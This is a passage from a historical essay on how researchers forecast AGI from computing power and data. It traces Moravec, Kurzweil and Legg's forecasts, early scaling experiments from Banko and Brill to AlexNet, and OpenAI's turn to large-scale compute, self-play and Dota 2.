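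Hanson also asked whether, on Moravec's theory, the field should dismiss most of its researchers and buy supercomputers for the rest. Moravec gave an example in which 1,000 researchers with ordinary workstations have enough power for human-level AI in year 20. If the field keeps only ten researchers and gives each a machine costing $10 million a year, the hardware is ready in year 14. But Moravec did not believe that ten people could do the necessary trial and error in that time. He considered computing power the "pacing factor" for AI, but people still had to make many discoveries.

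Sandberg, commenting on the same paper, questioned extrapolating from the retina to the brain. The retina is flat and highly specialised, whereas the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, is a dense three-dimensional network. Sandberg also noted that the brain has only 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina. Scaling by neuron count instead of volume would lower the estimate to between 1 million and 10 million MIPS. Sandberg nevertheless concluded, apparently by mistake, that Moravec's figure might be too small. He separately calculated a figure of 10 billion MIPS from the connections between groups of cortical neurons.

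Moravec defended the use of volume, arguing that evolution can as easily make two small neurons as one large one. He conceded that the retina might be either more or less computationally dense than the rest of the brain. The estimates in this exchange span four orders of magnitude, or about 13 years of growth if computing power doubles every year and 27 if it doubles every two years.

### Kurzweil and the software objection

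The inventor Ray Kurzweil brought similar reasoning to a much larger audience. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), he estimated the brain's computing power by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and by 200 calculations a second per connection. The result, 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second, was 200 times Moravec's figure, but Kurzweil still expected $1,000 to buy that much computing power by about 2023.

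He reached such an early date partly because he thought computing power per dollar was growing at an increasing rate. By his count, it had doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, then every two years, and was now doubling every year. He also assumed that future machines would mostly do the simple calculations that neural networks require, which he thought were at least 100 times cheaper than ordinary ones.

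Kurzweil pointed out that even an error of several orders of magnitude in estimating the brain's computing power would shift the date by relatively few years. This is correct as long as computing power keeps growing fast, and it explains how people who disagreed so much about the brain could give similar dates for when hardware would match it.

A computer as powerful as a brain still needs software, and Kurzweil agreed that the hardware was "necessary but not sufficient". In Edge's *The Singularity*, he said many observers accepted his hardware forecast and that the software was the more controversial part. His main plan was to copy the brain's design by scanning it in ever finer detail and modelling it region by region.

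In Edge's *One Half an Argument*, Kurzweil estimated that software developers' productivity doubled about every six years. At that rate it would improve 32-fold over 30 years, while hardware performance that doubled every year would improve a billionfold. He still thought it conservative to expect detailed models of the brain's several hundred regions within 30 years, because brain scanning was also improving exponentially. He wrote that "the brain is not one big neural net", since its regions have different types of neurons and patterns of connection. That puts him closer to the weak scaling hypothesis than the strong one, although he also expected self-organising methods such as neural networks to produce complex behaviour their designers could not predict.

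In his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil predicted that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. AI Impacts reconstructs his argument in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* and finds that it leaves unclear whether the software would be ready in time. Kurzweil argued that understanding of the brain was growing exponentially, but he did not measure the growth of software in years or compare it with the growth of hardware.

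This book prompted Aaronson to write *The Singularity Is Far*. Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, made the software objection in more detail in 2011. According to AI Impacts' summary, *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, people could get the software by understanding the brain scientifically, duplicating brains, or building something equivalent from scratch. Allen thought that research would have to accelerate massively to produce a detailed scientific understanding by 2045. He and Kurzweil therefore disagreed mainly about the speed of neuroscience, which could not be determined from a chart of computer prices.

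John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI and Moravec's adviser, had taken the objection furthest. He wrote that existing computers were sufficient and that the field lacked only theoretical breakthroughs, which he jokingly put at "2 Newtons and 3 Einsteins". If he was right, the growth of computing power is almost no help in forecasting the date.

In his reply to Hanson, Moravec explained why he was optimistic about software. He argued that evolution had produced human intelligence with at most about 10¹⁸ "survival experiments", including all the failures, and that engineers had already repeated much of that work. He expected a growing robot industry to pay for the rest. His argument makes the search finite, but 10¹⁸ is a very loose upper limit, and nobody knew how many experiments an engineer could skip.

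According to the strong scaling hypothesis, a large enough network would learn the software for itself. Moravec and Kurzweil both valued programs that learn, but neither based his forecast on that claim.

### Legg's forecast of December 2009

Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind in 2010, traces his forecast to another of Kurzweil's books, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, which he read around 2001. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)* (2023), Legg recalled that the book persuaded him that computing power and data would both grow exponentially for decades. He thought this growth would increase the value of algorithms that could use more computing power and data, so people would probably find them. He also worked out that in the 2020s it should become possible to train a model on far more data than a person experiences in a lifetime.

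*Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, the blog post in which Legg (2009) published his forecast, puts more weight on neuroscience. It begins with a chart of the fastest supercomputers of the previous 50 years. Legg predicted that they would reach about 10¹⁸ operations a second by 2020 and 10²⁰ before 2030. The first prediction was close, since a supercomputer first passed 10¹⁸ in 2022 on the benchmark he used. Desktop computers were improving quickly too. Two high-end graphics cards already gave a PC about 10¹³ operations a second, a tenth of Moravec's figure for the brain if a floating-point operation counts as one instruction.

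Legg concluded that computing power was probably no longer an obstacle to AGI, and that "the main question is whether we can find the right algorithms". More power would still help, because researchers could use it to search for algorithms and to run less efficient ones.

Legg looked for those algorithms in the brain, which he described as "a fairly sensible looking AGI design". One part of that design is a reinforcement learning system that works roughly by temporal difference learning, in which an animal or program keeps correcting its prediction of future reward as new information comes in. When he asked leading experts whether they would understand this system within ten years, they said they already had a pretty good idea of how it worked.

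The cortex was the hard part, and Legg doubted that neuroscientists would help much with it for at least five years, so he turned to machine learning instead. He guessed that within ten years, deep belief networks and several similar kinds of model would become powerful enough "to essentially fill the role of cortex within an AGI". A deep belief network is a neural network with many layers, each of which learns to model patterns in the layer below it. Legg had recently read that graphics cards could train large networks of this kind about 100 times faster than ordinary processors.

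David Wood (2009), in *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020’s*, reported on a talk Legg gave that October. Legg expected three things by the early 2020s: desktop computers capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, powerful algorithms that explain and replicate deep belief networks, and a fair understanding of reinforcement learning in the brain. Many groups would then build brain-like systems, and the most promising would get time on supercomputers a thousand times faster than a desktop. Legg worried that superhuman intelligence might emerge suddenly at that point, before anyone had a practical theory of how to make it safe.

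So in 2009 Legg held the weak scaling hypothesis, that researchers had to find the right modules first, and only then would a much larger computer turn a nearly human-level system into something more. Branwen's *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020) describes the weak version partly in phrases from Legg's post.

### How narrow the forecast was

Legg's most likely year was 2025, his mean was 2028, and his 90% range ran from 2018 to 2036. The mean was later than the mode because he gave some probability to the 2030s. The range was strikingly narrow for someone who thought that important algorithms were still missing. It was narrow because he believed that only a few pieces were missing and that researchers would find them within about a decade. His supercomputer chart could not have been the reason, since it contained nothing about when anyone would find those algorithms. In a comment below the post,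 he argued that each hint from neuroscience sharply reduced the number of designs left to consider.

At the end of 2011 Legg left the forecast unchanged and described it as a log-normal distribution with a mean of 2028 and a mode of 2025, assuming no disaster such as a nuclear war. In a log-normal distribution the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve, so the late tail is longer than the early one. Two numbers, μ and σ, fix its shape:

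mode = e^(μ − σ²)  median = e^μ  mean = e^(μ + σ²/2)

Legg's mode is 15 years after the start of 2010, and his mean is 18 years after it. In a lognormal distribution, the mean divided by the mode equals e^(3σ²/2). Here that ratio is 1.2, so σ is about 0.35 and the median is 16.9 years, or about 2027. The central 90% of the distribution runs from about 2020 to 2040, slightly wider than the range he stated. Measuring from 2012 instead barely changes these dates.

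The difference may come from how he chose his range. The shortest interval that contains 90% of the fitted curve runs from 2018 to 2037, almost exactly the range he gave in 2009.

On the fitted log-normal curve, the wait until a 90% chance of AGI is about 2.4 times the wait until a 10% chance. The ratio was about five for the median answers of the most-cited AI researchers in Müller and Bostrom's survey. Legg gave a much wider forecast than the curve when Kruel interviewed him in 2011. Asked for the years by which AGI would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of arriving, assuming that no catastrophe halted progress, he answered 2018, 2028 and 2050. His wait for 90% was between five and six times his wait for 10%, so he was about as unsure as those researchers. The curve gives less than a 1% chance of AGI arriving after 2050, whereas his answer gives 10%.

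The two forecasts agree on the middle of the distribution, which is also the part that has changed the least. Legg told Patel in 2023 that there was a 50% chance of AGI by 2028, and he later gave the same odds for a "minimal" version, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*.

### Shulman's objection

Carl Shulman, a researcher who studied the risks of advanced AI, wrote the first comment on Legg's 2009 post. He doubted that most people with ability and knowledge of AI and neuroscience comparable to Legg's would give similar dates. If they would not, he argued, Legg needed a good explanation of why they disagreed before he could assign a 90% probability to an 18-year window.

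Legg replied that he knew very few people who followed theoretical neuroscience, wanted to apply it to AGI and thought about the exponential growth of computing. Those he had asked gave roughly similar estimates, though he admitted that this was "quite likely a selection bias". Shulman then named Josh Tenenbaum, a cognitive scientist at MIT with strong expertise in both fields, who disagreed very strongly, especially with the 90%. Legg answered "Let's hope that he's right", and added that he did not expect cognitive science to contribute much to AGI. When Shulman asked how much of it he had read, Legg said not a lot.

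Shulman had the better argument. Legg had defined the relevant experts so narrowly that most of them already shared his premises, and he dismissed Tenenbaum's field without knowing it well. These are good reasons to widen the range, but they don't show that 2028 was too early.

Legg's date was also about as far ahead as the predictions that Armstrong and Sotala found most common. He had already been giving 2025 for a decade, starting when it was about 25 years away, so his date had not receded as time passed, which people often suspect such predictions do.

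### "Fear of being labelled a crank"

Further down the comments, Legg explained why so few researchers argued about AGI in public. Most of those he knew had almost no internet presence and left AGI out of their papers "for fear of being labelled a crank" in their academic circles. If he was right, published forecasts left out some insiders who expected AGI fairly soon. Surveys at AGI conferences had the opposite bias, so neither source could be used to tell how many researchers privately agreed with Legg.

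Branwen became interested in AI in 2004, when dates like 2028 seemed impossibly far away. Branwen followed the arguments from computing power closely but thought they "smacked of numerology". Their advocates seemed to assume that the right algorithms would turn up once the hardware existed, and at the time nobody had a general algorithm that became intelligent when given more computing power. In 2020, after GPT-3, Branwen conceded, "I was wrong and they were right."

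## Early results with more data, larger networks and faster chips, 2001 to 2014

Long before GPT-3 changed Branwen's mind, researchers in language and vision had begun to find ordinary learning methods that kept improving at a single task with more data, more parameters or faster chips. One of the earliest results, from 2001, came from an attempt to build a better grammar checker.

### A thousand times more text

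Michele Banko and Eric Brill, of Microsoft, had limited time to work on the grammar checker. They could have spent it on new algorithms, but they decided to see first what happened if they gave existing methods much more text (*Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation*, 2001).

Banko and Brill's programs had to choose between words that people often confuse, such as "then" and "than" or "weather" and "whether". Well-edited text already contains the right answers, so nobody had to label examples by hand. Banko and Brill collected a billion words, a thousand times more than anyone had used for this task. They trained four methods on larger and larger portions of this text and tested each on a million words from the *Wall Street Journal*.

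Each tenfold increase in text raised accuracy by roughly the same amount, all the way to a billion words. A companion paper by Banko and Brill, *Mitigating the Paucity-of-Data Problem*, suggests why others had missed this. Banko and Brill plotted accuracy for up to a million words on an ordinary axis, and the curve seemed to level off because each gain of the same size took ten times as much text as the one before.

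The ranking of the methods also changed with the amount of training text. The simplest method looked only at the words immediately before and after the gap and chose whichever answer had appeared there most often. It was among the best when every method had a million words, and the worst when every method had a billion. Trained on 10 million words, it beat every other method trained on one million. The experiment therefore supports the popular lesson that simple methods with more data beat clever ones with less, but not that simple methods win when all of them have plenty of data. Branwen's *The Scaling Hypothesis* cites it as an early case of learning curves that cross, which means that the method that does best on a small dataset may not do best on a large one.

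Banko and Brill examined the mistakes one method still made after training on a billion words. In 57% of them, the sentence contained a useful clue that had not appeared in the training text, so more text might have helped. In 42%, more text would not have helped because the features the method used were not enough to determine the answer.

Free labels are also unusual. Banko and Brill trained ten classifiers on a million labelled words, had them label more text, and kept only the labels on which all ten agreed. Accuracy at choosing between "then" and "than" rose from 96.2% to 97.2% with 100 million words of text, but fell to 95.9% with 500 million. Training on a billion correctly labelled words gave 98.8%. Banko and Brill estimated that paying people to check the grammatical category of each of a billion words, a task without free labels, would cost $15 million, which they considered clearly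 infeasible.

### Memorising the web

Google researchers Halevy, Norvig and Pereira made a more general case for data in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data* (2009). They pointed out that machine learning had succeeded at speech recognition and translation but had made less progress on many easier tasks. People transcribe speech and translate documents every day, which produces enormous numbers of worked examples. Examples of sentences with the parts of speech labeled are scarcer, because few people label them unless a researcher pays them to.

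Their examples included a program by James Hays and Alexei Efros that removes an unwanted object from a photograph and fills the hole with pieces of other photographs. The same algorithm worked poorly with thousands of photographs to choose from and quite well with millions.

Halevy and colleagues attributed such successes mainly to memorisation. The translation systems of the time consisted largely of huge tables of phrases, and their designers added general rules only where these worked better than the tables. For many tasks, they thought, a billion or so examples come close to covering every case that matters. They distrusted abstract representations that don't correspond to any human word, because these are hard to learn or check and tend to lose information.

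The strong scaling hypothesis also calls for a lot of data, but for nearly the opposite reason. It holds that a network with enough varied data will find abstractions because it cannot memorise everything. A bigger phrase table would not bring AGI closer, because AGI has to cope with situations that nobody has recorded. Google's later work on images fits the scaling hypothesis's explanation better. *Revisiting the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data* (2017) found that training on hundreds of millions of images with noisy labels improved the networks' learned representations, which in turn improved performance on every vision task studied.

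### Why graphics chips suit neural networks

An artificial neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a parameter and adds up the results. A layer of 1,000 neurons with 1,000 inputs each therefore needs a million multiplications, none of which depends on the result of another. An ordinary processor has a few cores and uses much of its circuitry to store data nearby and manage the order of its instructions, which suits programs in which each step depends on the last. A graphics chip, designed to calculate the colours of many pixels at once, uses more of its circuitry for arithmetic. The graphics card that Raina, Madhavan and Ng (2009) used in *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors* had 240 cores and could keep thousands of calculations going at the same time.

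Other groups had sped up simpler learning methods by dividing the examples among processors. This is difficult with deep belief networks, the layered networks on which Legg based part of his forecast, because training adjusts the parameters after every small batch of examples and each adjustment depends on the last. Raina and colleagues instead split up the arithmetic within each adjustment.

They also had to limit how often data moved on and off the card. When they multiplied two grids of 1,000 by 1,000 numbers, the multiplication took only 0.5% of the total time and moving the numbers took the rest. So they kept all the parameters on the card throughout training and copied the examples over in large batches. These are the times they measured for training a single layer on a million examples:

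| Parameters | Ordinary dual-core processor | Graphics card | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 million | 8 minutes | 39 seconds | 13 times |
| 4 million | 50 minutes | 3 minutes | 16 times |
| 37 million | 26 hours | 23 minutes | 68 times |
| 45 million | 35 hours | 29 minutes | 73 times |

The graphics card helped most with the largest networks, which keep more of its cores busy. The deep belief networks that Raina and colleagues found in earlier papers had between 1.6 and 3.8 million parameters. The card let them train a network with nearly 100 million parameters in about a day, instead of several weeks.

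But they measured only speed. They expected larger networks to perform better too, partly by analogy with Banko and Brill's results, but did not test this.

### Plain networks and handwritten digits

Deep networks had a reputation for being almost impossible to train with backpropagation, the standard algorithm. Backpropagation starts with the error at the output and works backwards to find how much each parameter contributed to it. The error signal can shrink exponentially as it passes back through the layers, so the earliest layers hardly learn. Deep belief networks avoid the problem by learning one layer at a time from unlabelled data. In *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*, Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010) wondered whether plain deep networks really failed or just needed more training.

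MNIST is a standard collection of handwritten digits, with 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Researchers had been competing on it for more than a decade with increasingly complicated methods. Cireşan and colleagues instead trained five plain networks on it by backpropagation, which they called an "ancient algorithm", using a graphics card that made training about 40 times faster. Before each pass through the data, their program stretched, rotated and warped every image, so a network rarely trained on the same image twice.

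| Hidden layers | Parameters | Training time | Errors on 10,000 test digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 million | 23 hours | 49 |
| 3 | 3.3 million | 44 hours | 46 |
| 4 | 6.7 million | 67 hours | 41 |
| 5 | 12.1 million | 115 hours | 35 |
| 9 | 8.9 million | 108 hours | 44 |

The best earlier methods had made 39 and 40 errors. A lead of four digits in 10,000 could be luck, but a plain network had at least matched much more elaborate systems. Among the first four networks, the larger one always made fewer errors. The nine-layer network had more parameters than the four-layer one but did worse, so the shape of a network mattered as well as its size.

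The method also relied on some knowledge of handwriting, which Cireşan and colleagues applied to the training data instead of the network's design. The warping imitated small tremors of the hand, and the program rotated 1s and 7s less than other digits because those two look alike.

"Deep, Big, Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition" concluded that progress in hardware "may be more important than advances in algorithms and software", though it predicted that the best future methods would combine the two. This is close to the strong scaling hypothesis, but the evidence came from one small task. Training the paper's best network took more than 10¹⁵ parameter updates. If each update took a few operations, GPT-3 later used tens of millions of times as much compute.

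### A billion connections and no labels

Andrew Ng, who had worked with Raina on graphics chips, also took part in a much larger experiment at Google on learning from images without labels. In *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011) took one frame from each of 10 million YouTube videos and trained a network to reconstruct the images from its own internal description of them. The network had a billion parameters, about 80 times as many as Cireşan's largest, and took three days to train on 1,000 machines with 16,000 processor cores in total.

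Nobody told the network what any image contained. Afterwards, Le and colleagues used a labelled test set to look for a single neuron whose activity separated faces from other things, and compared the best one with several controls:

| Method | Accuracy at detecting faces |
|---|---|
| Always answering "not a face" | 64.8% |
| Best neuron before training | 67.0% |
| Best neuron in a single trained layer | 71.0% |
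| Best neuron after training without images of faces | 72.5% |
| Best of 100,000 simple filters | 74.0% |
| Best neuron in the full network | 81.7% |

The fall to 72.5% is good evidence that the neuron had learned about faces from the video frames. Other neurons detected cats and human bodies with about 75% and 77% accuracy, so they were real detectors but far from reliable.

Le and colleagues then trained the network further, with labels, to sort photographs into 22,000 categories. It got 15.8% right, compared with 9.3% for the best earlier system and less than 0.005% for random guessing. The same network got 13.6% without the unlabelled training, so about two-thirds of the improvement over the earlier system came from other changes. On an older version of the task with 10,000 categories, the network beat the record only with the unlabelled training, falling just short without it.

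Educating Silicon's *Large Scale Deep Learning at Google*, a 2012 blog post by someone who worked at Google, attributed the advance to "throwing more computation at the problem", which leaves out the network's design. When Le and colleagues removed the parts of the network that even out local contrast and retrained it, accuracy on faces dropped to 78.5%.

The 16,000 cores also turned out to be unnecessary. In *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems* (2013), Coates and colleagues distinguished "scaling out" to many machines from "scaling up" with graphics chips, and trained a network of the same size on three servers with four graphics cards each. Counting processors is therefore a poor way to compare experiments, which is one reason forecasters count arithmetic operations instead.

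### The ImageNet contest of 2012

ImageNet is a collection of more than 15 million hand-labelled photographs. From 2010 its creators held an annual contest with 1,000 categories and about 1.2 million training images. A program could make five guesses about each test image, and it made an error if none was right. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, of the University of Toronto, won in 2012 with an error rate of 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up.

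*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012) describes the network now usually called AlexNet. It had 60 million parameters, and training took five to six days on two graphics cards with 3 gigabytes of memory each. Google's network had nearly 17 times as many parameters and had needed a thousand machines.

AlexNet could learn from less data because it was a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters at every position in an image instead of learning separate ones for each position. This design builds in the assumptions that neighbouring pixels are related and that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears. Krizhevsky and colleagues wrote that a network for this task needs "lots of prior knowledge to compensate for all the data we do not have", whereas a believer in pure scale would prefer to have more data.

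They also needed several other techniques. A simpler formula for a neuron's output made training several times faster, and they said they could not have experimented with such large networks without it. To stop the network from memorising its training images, they used dropout, which switched off a random half of the neurons in two layers at each step. They also cropped and mirrored the training images to produce 2,048 times as many.

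One of their comparisons comes close to isolating the effect of size. A version with half as many filters in each convolutional layer, small enough to fit on a single graphics card, had an error rate 1.2 percentage points higher. Doubling the filters clearly helped, but the gain was small beside the full system's 11-point lead over the runner-up. Results also got worse when they removed any one of the five convolutional layers, though each held no more than 1% of the parameters. The contest showed that a large learned network could beat systems that experts had designed by hand, but it did not test a large network against a small one.

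Krizhevsky and colleagues nevertheless expected more from scale, writing that all their experiments suggested their results would improve "simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets to become available". In a prologue to a 2017 reprint, they recalled that a leading vision conference had rejected a paper by Yann LeCun and collaborators because it used neural networks and so offered no insight into how to design a vision system. They also wrote that backpropagation had disappointed people in the 1980s because deep networks "needed far more labeled data and hugely more computation".

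This explanation resembles Moravec's account of AI's slow progress from 1960 to 1990. It is somewhat too simple, because dropout and the faster neurons also helped. But both were modest changes to a method that most of the field had given up on, and neither gave the network any information about objects such as dogs or cars.

### Sutskever's argument that success was bound to come

In December 2014 Sutskever, by then at Google, gave a talk at NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, about a neural network that translated English into French. He used the talk to argue that a large enough network with enough data was bound to succeed. The argument starts with the speed of the brain:

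1. A biological neuron fires at most about 100 times a second.
2. People can recognise an object in about a tenth of a second, so the neurons involved have time for only about ten steps in a row.
3. If artificial neurons are similar enough to biological ones, a network with about ten large layers can do anything that a person can do in a tenth of a second.
4. Such a network has too many parameters for a small dataset to determine. With enough labelled examples, training will find values that work.

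Sutskever concluded that with a very large dataset and a very large network, "success is guaranteed".

The first three steps make it plausible that a suitable network exists. The argument depends mostly on the last step, that training will find this network, because a network can exist that no known method can find. Sutskever had no proof of this step and relied on experience with networks such as AlexNet. The guarantee also applies only where someone can supply enough examples of the right answer. People need far longer than a tenth of a second to plan a project or prove a theorem, and nobody had millions of labelled examples of either. The argument therefore applied well to perception and similar quick judgements, but hardly at all to much of what AGI would have to do.

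In a 2020 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, Sutskever said that the ideas behind deep learning had existed for a long time, but researchers had lacked labelled data and computing power. Once those arrived, he said, researchers still needed the conviction that existing methods would work with large amounts of both.

Some of the earlier experiments support him. Banko and Brill found that the average training text in papers at one language conference had not grown between 1995 and 2000, although the amount of text online had grown enormously. Collecting their own billion words took no new invention, only the belief that it was worth doing. Cireşan and colleagues asked why nobody had published results from very large plain networks on MNIST, but they also gave a practical reason. Training one on an ordinary processor could take months, so believing in large networks would have helped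 a researcher very little before graphics chips became cheap.

The remark also comes from someone whose approach had succeeded. Other researchers were just as convinced that hand-written rules or logic would lead to AI, but interviewers rarely ask them about the value of conviction.

### Larger but not more general

By the end of 2014 there was good evidence that more data and larger networks improved performance at a range of tasks. But each system did only one job. AlexNet sorted photographs into 1,000 categories but could not read a sentence, and Cireşan's networks recognized only the ten digits. Le's network came closest to an exception, because it learned to detect faces, cats and bodies without labels, but it could only respond to their appearance.

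A learning method can be general even if every system it produces is narrow. Backpropagation on graphics chips worked for recognising digits, classifying photographs and translating text, which made it more plausible that researchers would not have to invent a separate method for each ability. These results are evidence against the weak scaling hypothesis, at least for perception. They leave open whether one network could acquire many abilities at once, or learn a new one without thousands of labelled examples, as a person can.

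The experiments also gave forecasters little to extrapolate. Most changed the network, the data and the training tricks together, so nobody could work out how much a tenfold increase in compute improved results. Banko and Brill measured a steady gain, but in accuracy at choosing between confusable words, which cannot rise above 100%. Systematic measurements across several kinds of task came later, in work such as *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017). Even a perfect curve for ImageNet would have had the same flaw as Levy's and Kurzweil's chess ratings, because no error rate on photographs indicates that AGI has arrived.

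Surveys from these years show no visible effect of these results on AGI forecasts. The most-cited AI researchers who answered Müller and Bostrom in 2012 and 2013 gave the same median year for a 50% chance of AGI as the people Sandberg and Bostrom had polled in early 2011. Because the two groups were different, this comparison could miss a shift of a few years, but a widespread move towards the strong scaling hypothesis should have been easier to see.

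## How AI laboratories came to plan around computing power, 2015 to 2018

In December 2015, a year after his talk on why large networks were bound to succeed, Sutskever left Google to found OpenAI, a non-profit research laboratory, with Elon Musk, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and others. They set out to hire brilliant people who would have new ideas, but less than two years later they were trying to work out how to pay for a data centre. Musk later sued OpenAI, and the dispute made public many of the emails in which the founders changed their minds.

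### Ideas and people first

*OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects these messages in order. The founders first planned to raise $100 million. Musk wanted to announce $1 billion, because a smaller figure would sound hopeless compared with what Google and Facebook were spending. On launch day he told the new staff that their most important consideration was "recruitment of the best people".

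In February 2016 Musk wrote that he was surprised it was taking so long to work out how a machine could learn concepts. Sutskever replied that this was only one of several unsolved problems. Machines also had to learn without labelled examples, apply what they learned in one task to another, and keep learning over their lifetimes. They still did badly with language. "We can't build AI today because we lack key ideas", he wrote. He added that computers might also be too slow, but nobody could tell. He thought large clusters of computers were worth having, but less important than the top people who produced powerful ideas.

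Sutskever had not really reversed his 2014 position. He had guaranteed success only for problems with labelled examples, and most of the problems on his 2016 list had none.

### The change in 2017

*OpenAI and Elon Musk* (OpenAI, 2024) dates the change to early 2017, when the founders realised that AGI would take vast amounts of computing power and began to calculate how much. They concluded that they would need billions of dollars a year. OpenAI wrote this account while defending itself in court, where it gave the need for money as its reason for setting up a for-profit arm. But the emails it published that December, in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* (2024), show that Sutskever was making much the same argument by the summer of 2017.

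In June Sutskever reported that 95% of progress came from being able to run big experiments quickly. A large cluster had once let a laboratory run many experiments at the same time, but not finish a single large one sooner, so universities could still compete with Google. Researchers had since learned to join hundreds of processors together, and could now run an experiment 100 times larger in about the same time. He thought a laboratory now needed a cluster 10 to 100 times larger than before to compete. OpenAI needed ten times as many graphics chips within two months.

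A longer email in July, headed "The business of building AGI", turned this into a plan. Sutskever argued that neural networks had been the right idea all along and had only needed modern hardware. He wrote that breakthroughs had consistently come from models that took 7 to 10 days to train, because researchers lose track of slower experiments and use a bigger model when experiments run faster. Hardware speed therefore determined which breakthroughs were possible, he argued. He compared computers to particle accelerators, since a physicist whose accelerator is too small cannot make up for it by being clever.

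Sutskever still thought that AGI needed several key ideas that were missing. Nobody knew how to build a system that was curious, that looked for underlying causes as a scientist does, or that could cope with situations unlike its training. But he now thought that a lack of hardware was holding up the search for these ideas, and he expected researchers to find the right algorithms once they had enough hardware to test them. This is the weak scaling hypothesis, and it is close to what Legg had written in 2009.

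He expected hardware for neural networks to become ten times faster every year for four or five years. He thought that in as little as four years, a single overnight experiment might use enough computing power to produce AGI, given the right algorithm, and that finding the algorithm would take another two to four years. That puts AGI between 2023 and 2025 at the earliest. He believed that less than $10 billion of hardware would be enough to build it. OpenAI then had 600 graphics chips, and he estimated that Google Brain, one of Google's AI groups, had about 100,000.

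His shorter-term forecasts were far too optimistic. He expected robotics to be "completely solved" within three years and AI to win programming competitions consistently, but neither had happened by July 2020. He also promised that OpenAI would completely solve adversarial examples (images altered slightly to fool a network) by the end of the following month, but researchers were still working on the problem years later.

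The email was partly a request for money, which gave Sutskever a reason to stress what money could buy. He may still have been sincere, and others without the same motive agreed with him. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who had moved to Tesla, wrote to Musk in January 2018 that computing power would be "necessary (and possibly even sufficient)" for AGI. He reasoned that the core algorithms had hardly changed since the 1990s, and that any laboratory could copy a new one as soon as someone published it. The phrase "possibly even sufficient" is the closest these emails come to the strong scaling hypothesis.

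By then OpenAI's plans had outgrown its funding. In August 2017 Brockman and Sutskever estimated that the data centre alone would cost $100 million, as much as the founders had first planned to raise in total. In January 2018 Brockman's plan for the next three years consisted of custom chips, a "massive AI data center" and the best software team. He told Musk that he and Sutskever could convince reputable people that AGI might arrive within ten years. Musk left the board in February, and in December he told them to raise "billions per year immediately or forget it". OpenAI announced its for-profit arm in March 2019.

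### Learning from self-play

Brockman's plan relied on self-play, in which a program improves by playing against copies of itself, and he thought that games had already shown it to work. His main example came from DeepMind, which Google had bought in 2014. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, in March 2016. AlphaGo had first learned from records of human games, but its successor AlphaGo Zero learned only by playing itself. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, then removed most of what was specific to Go and called the result AlphaZero. It learns in a loop:

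1. A neural network takes in a position and produces a probability *p* for each move and an estimate *v* of the game's final result.
2. A search program tries out many continuations, mostly those that the network rates highly. How often it tries each move gives a better set of probabilities, *π*.
3. The program picks moves for both sides using *π* until the game ends with a result *z*, which is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.
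4. Training adjusts the network's parameters *θ* to make this quantity smaller:

(z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term is the error in the predicted result, and the second is smallest when the network's probabilities match those from the search. The third keeps the parameters from growing too large. As the network improves, it guides the search better, and the improved search gives the network better moves to imitate.

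Silver and colleagues used the same algorithm for chess, Go and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, with almost no changes between them. In each game AlphaZero started from random play and then played 100 games against one of the strongest existing programs:

| Game | Opponent | Won | Drawn | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Stockfish | 28 | 72 | 0 |
| Shogi | Elmo | 90 | 2 | 8 |
| Go | AlphaGo Zero after three days of training | 60 | – | 40 |

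AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours of training, using 5,000 of Google's specialised chips just to generate the games it learned from. It won their match while examining far fewer positions, 80,000 a second against Stockfish's 70 million.

Self-play removes one of the main restrictions on Sutskever's 2014 argument, because a laboratory can turn computing power into examples of good moves without anyone labelling them. In June 2017 he told Musk that it gave researchers "something out of nothing". It works in chess because a computer can simulate the rules perfectly and always determine who has won, which it cannot do for running a company or curing a disease. The learning loop also had to be invented, since no amount of computing power would have made Stockfish work this way. The method was general, but Silver and colleagues trained a separate network for each game, so each network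 could play only one.

### Dota 2

OpenAI chose Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five try to destroy each other's base on a map that neither side can see in full. A program makes about 20,000 moves in a game, compared with about 80 in chess and 150 in Go, and chooses each one from thousands of possible actions. In August 2017 OpenAI's program beat the world's best players at a simplified one-against-one version. That night Musk called the win "the triggering event" and wrote that it was time for OpenAI's next step.

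The full version took until April 2019, when a system called OpenAI Five beat the world champions 2–0. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes the system as existing methods on an unprecedented scale. A network with 159 million parameters controlled each of the five characters, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm trained it over ten months, almost entirely through self-play. Training took about 770 petaflop/s-days, where one petaflop/s-day is a million billion operations a second for a day. The total was about 7 × 10²² FLOP, more than 100,000 times what AlexNet had needed.

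OpenAI then let the public play against the system for four days. The system won 99.4% of 7,257 games, or 99.0% excluding the 3,140 wins in which opponents abandoned the game. Twenty-nine teams beat it at least once.

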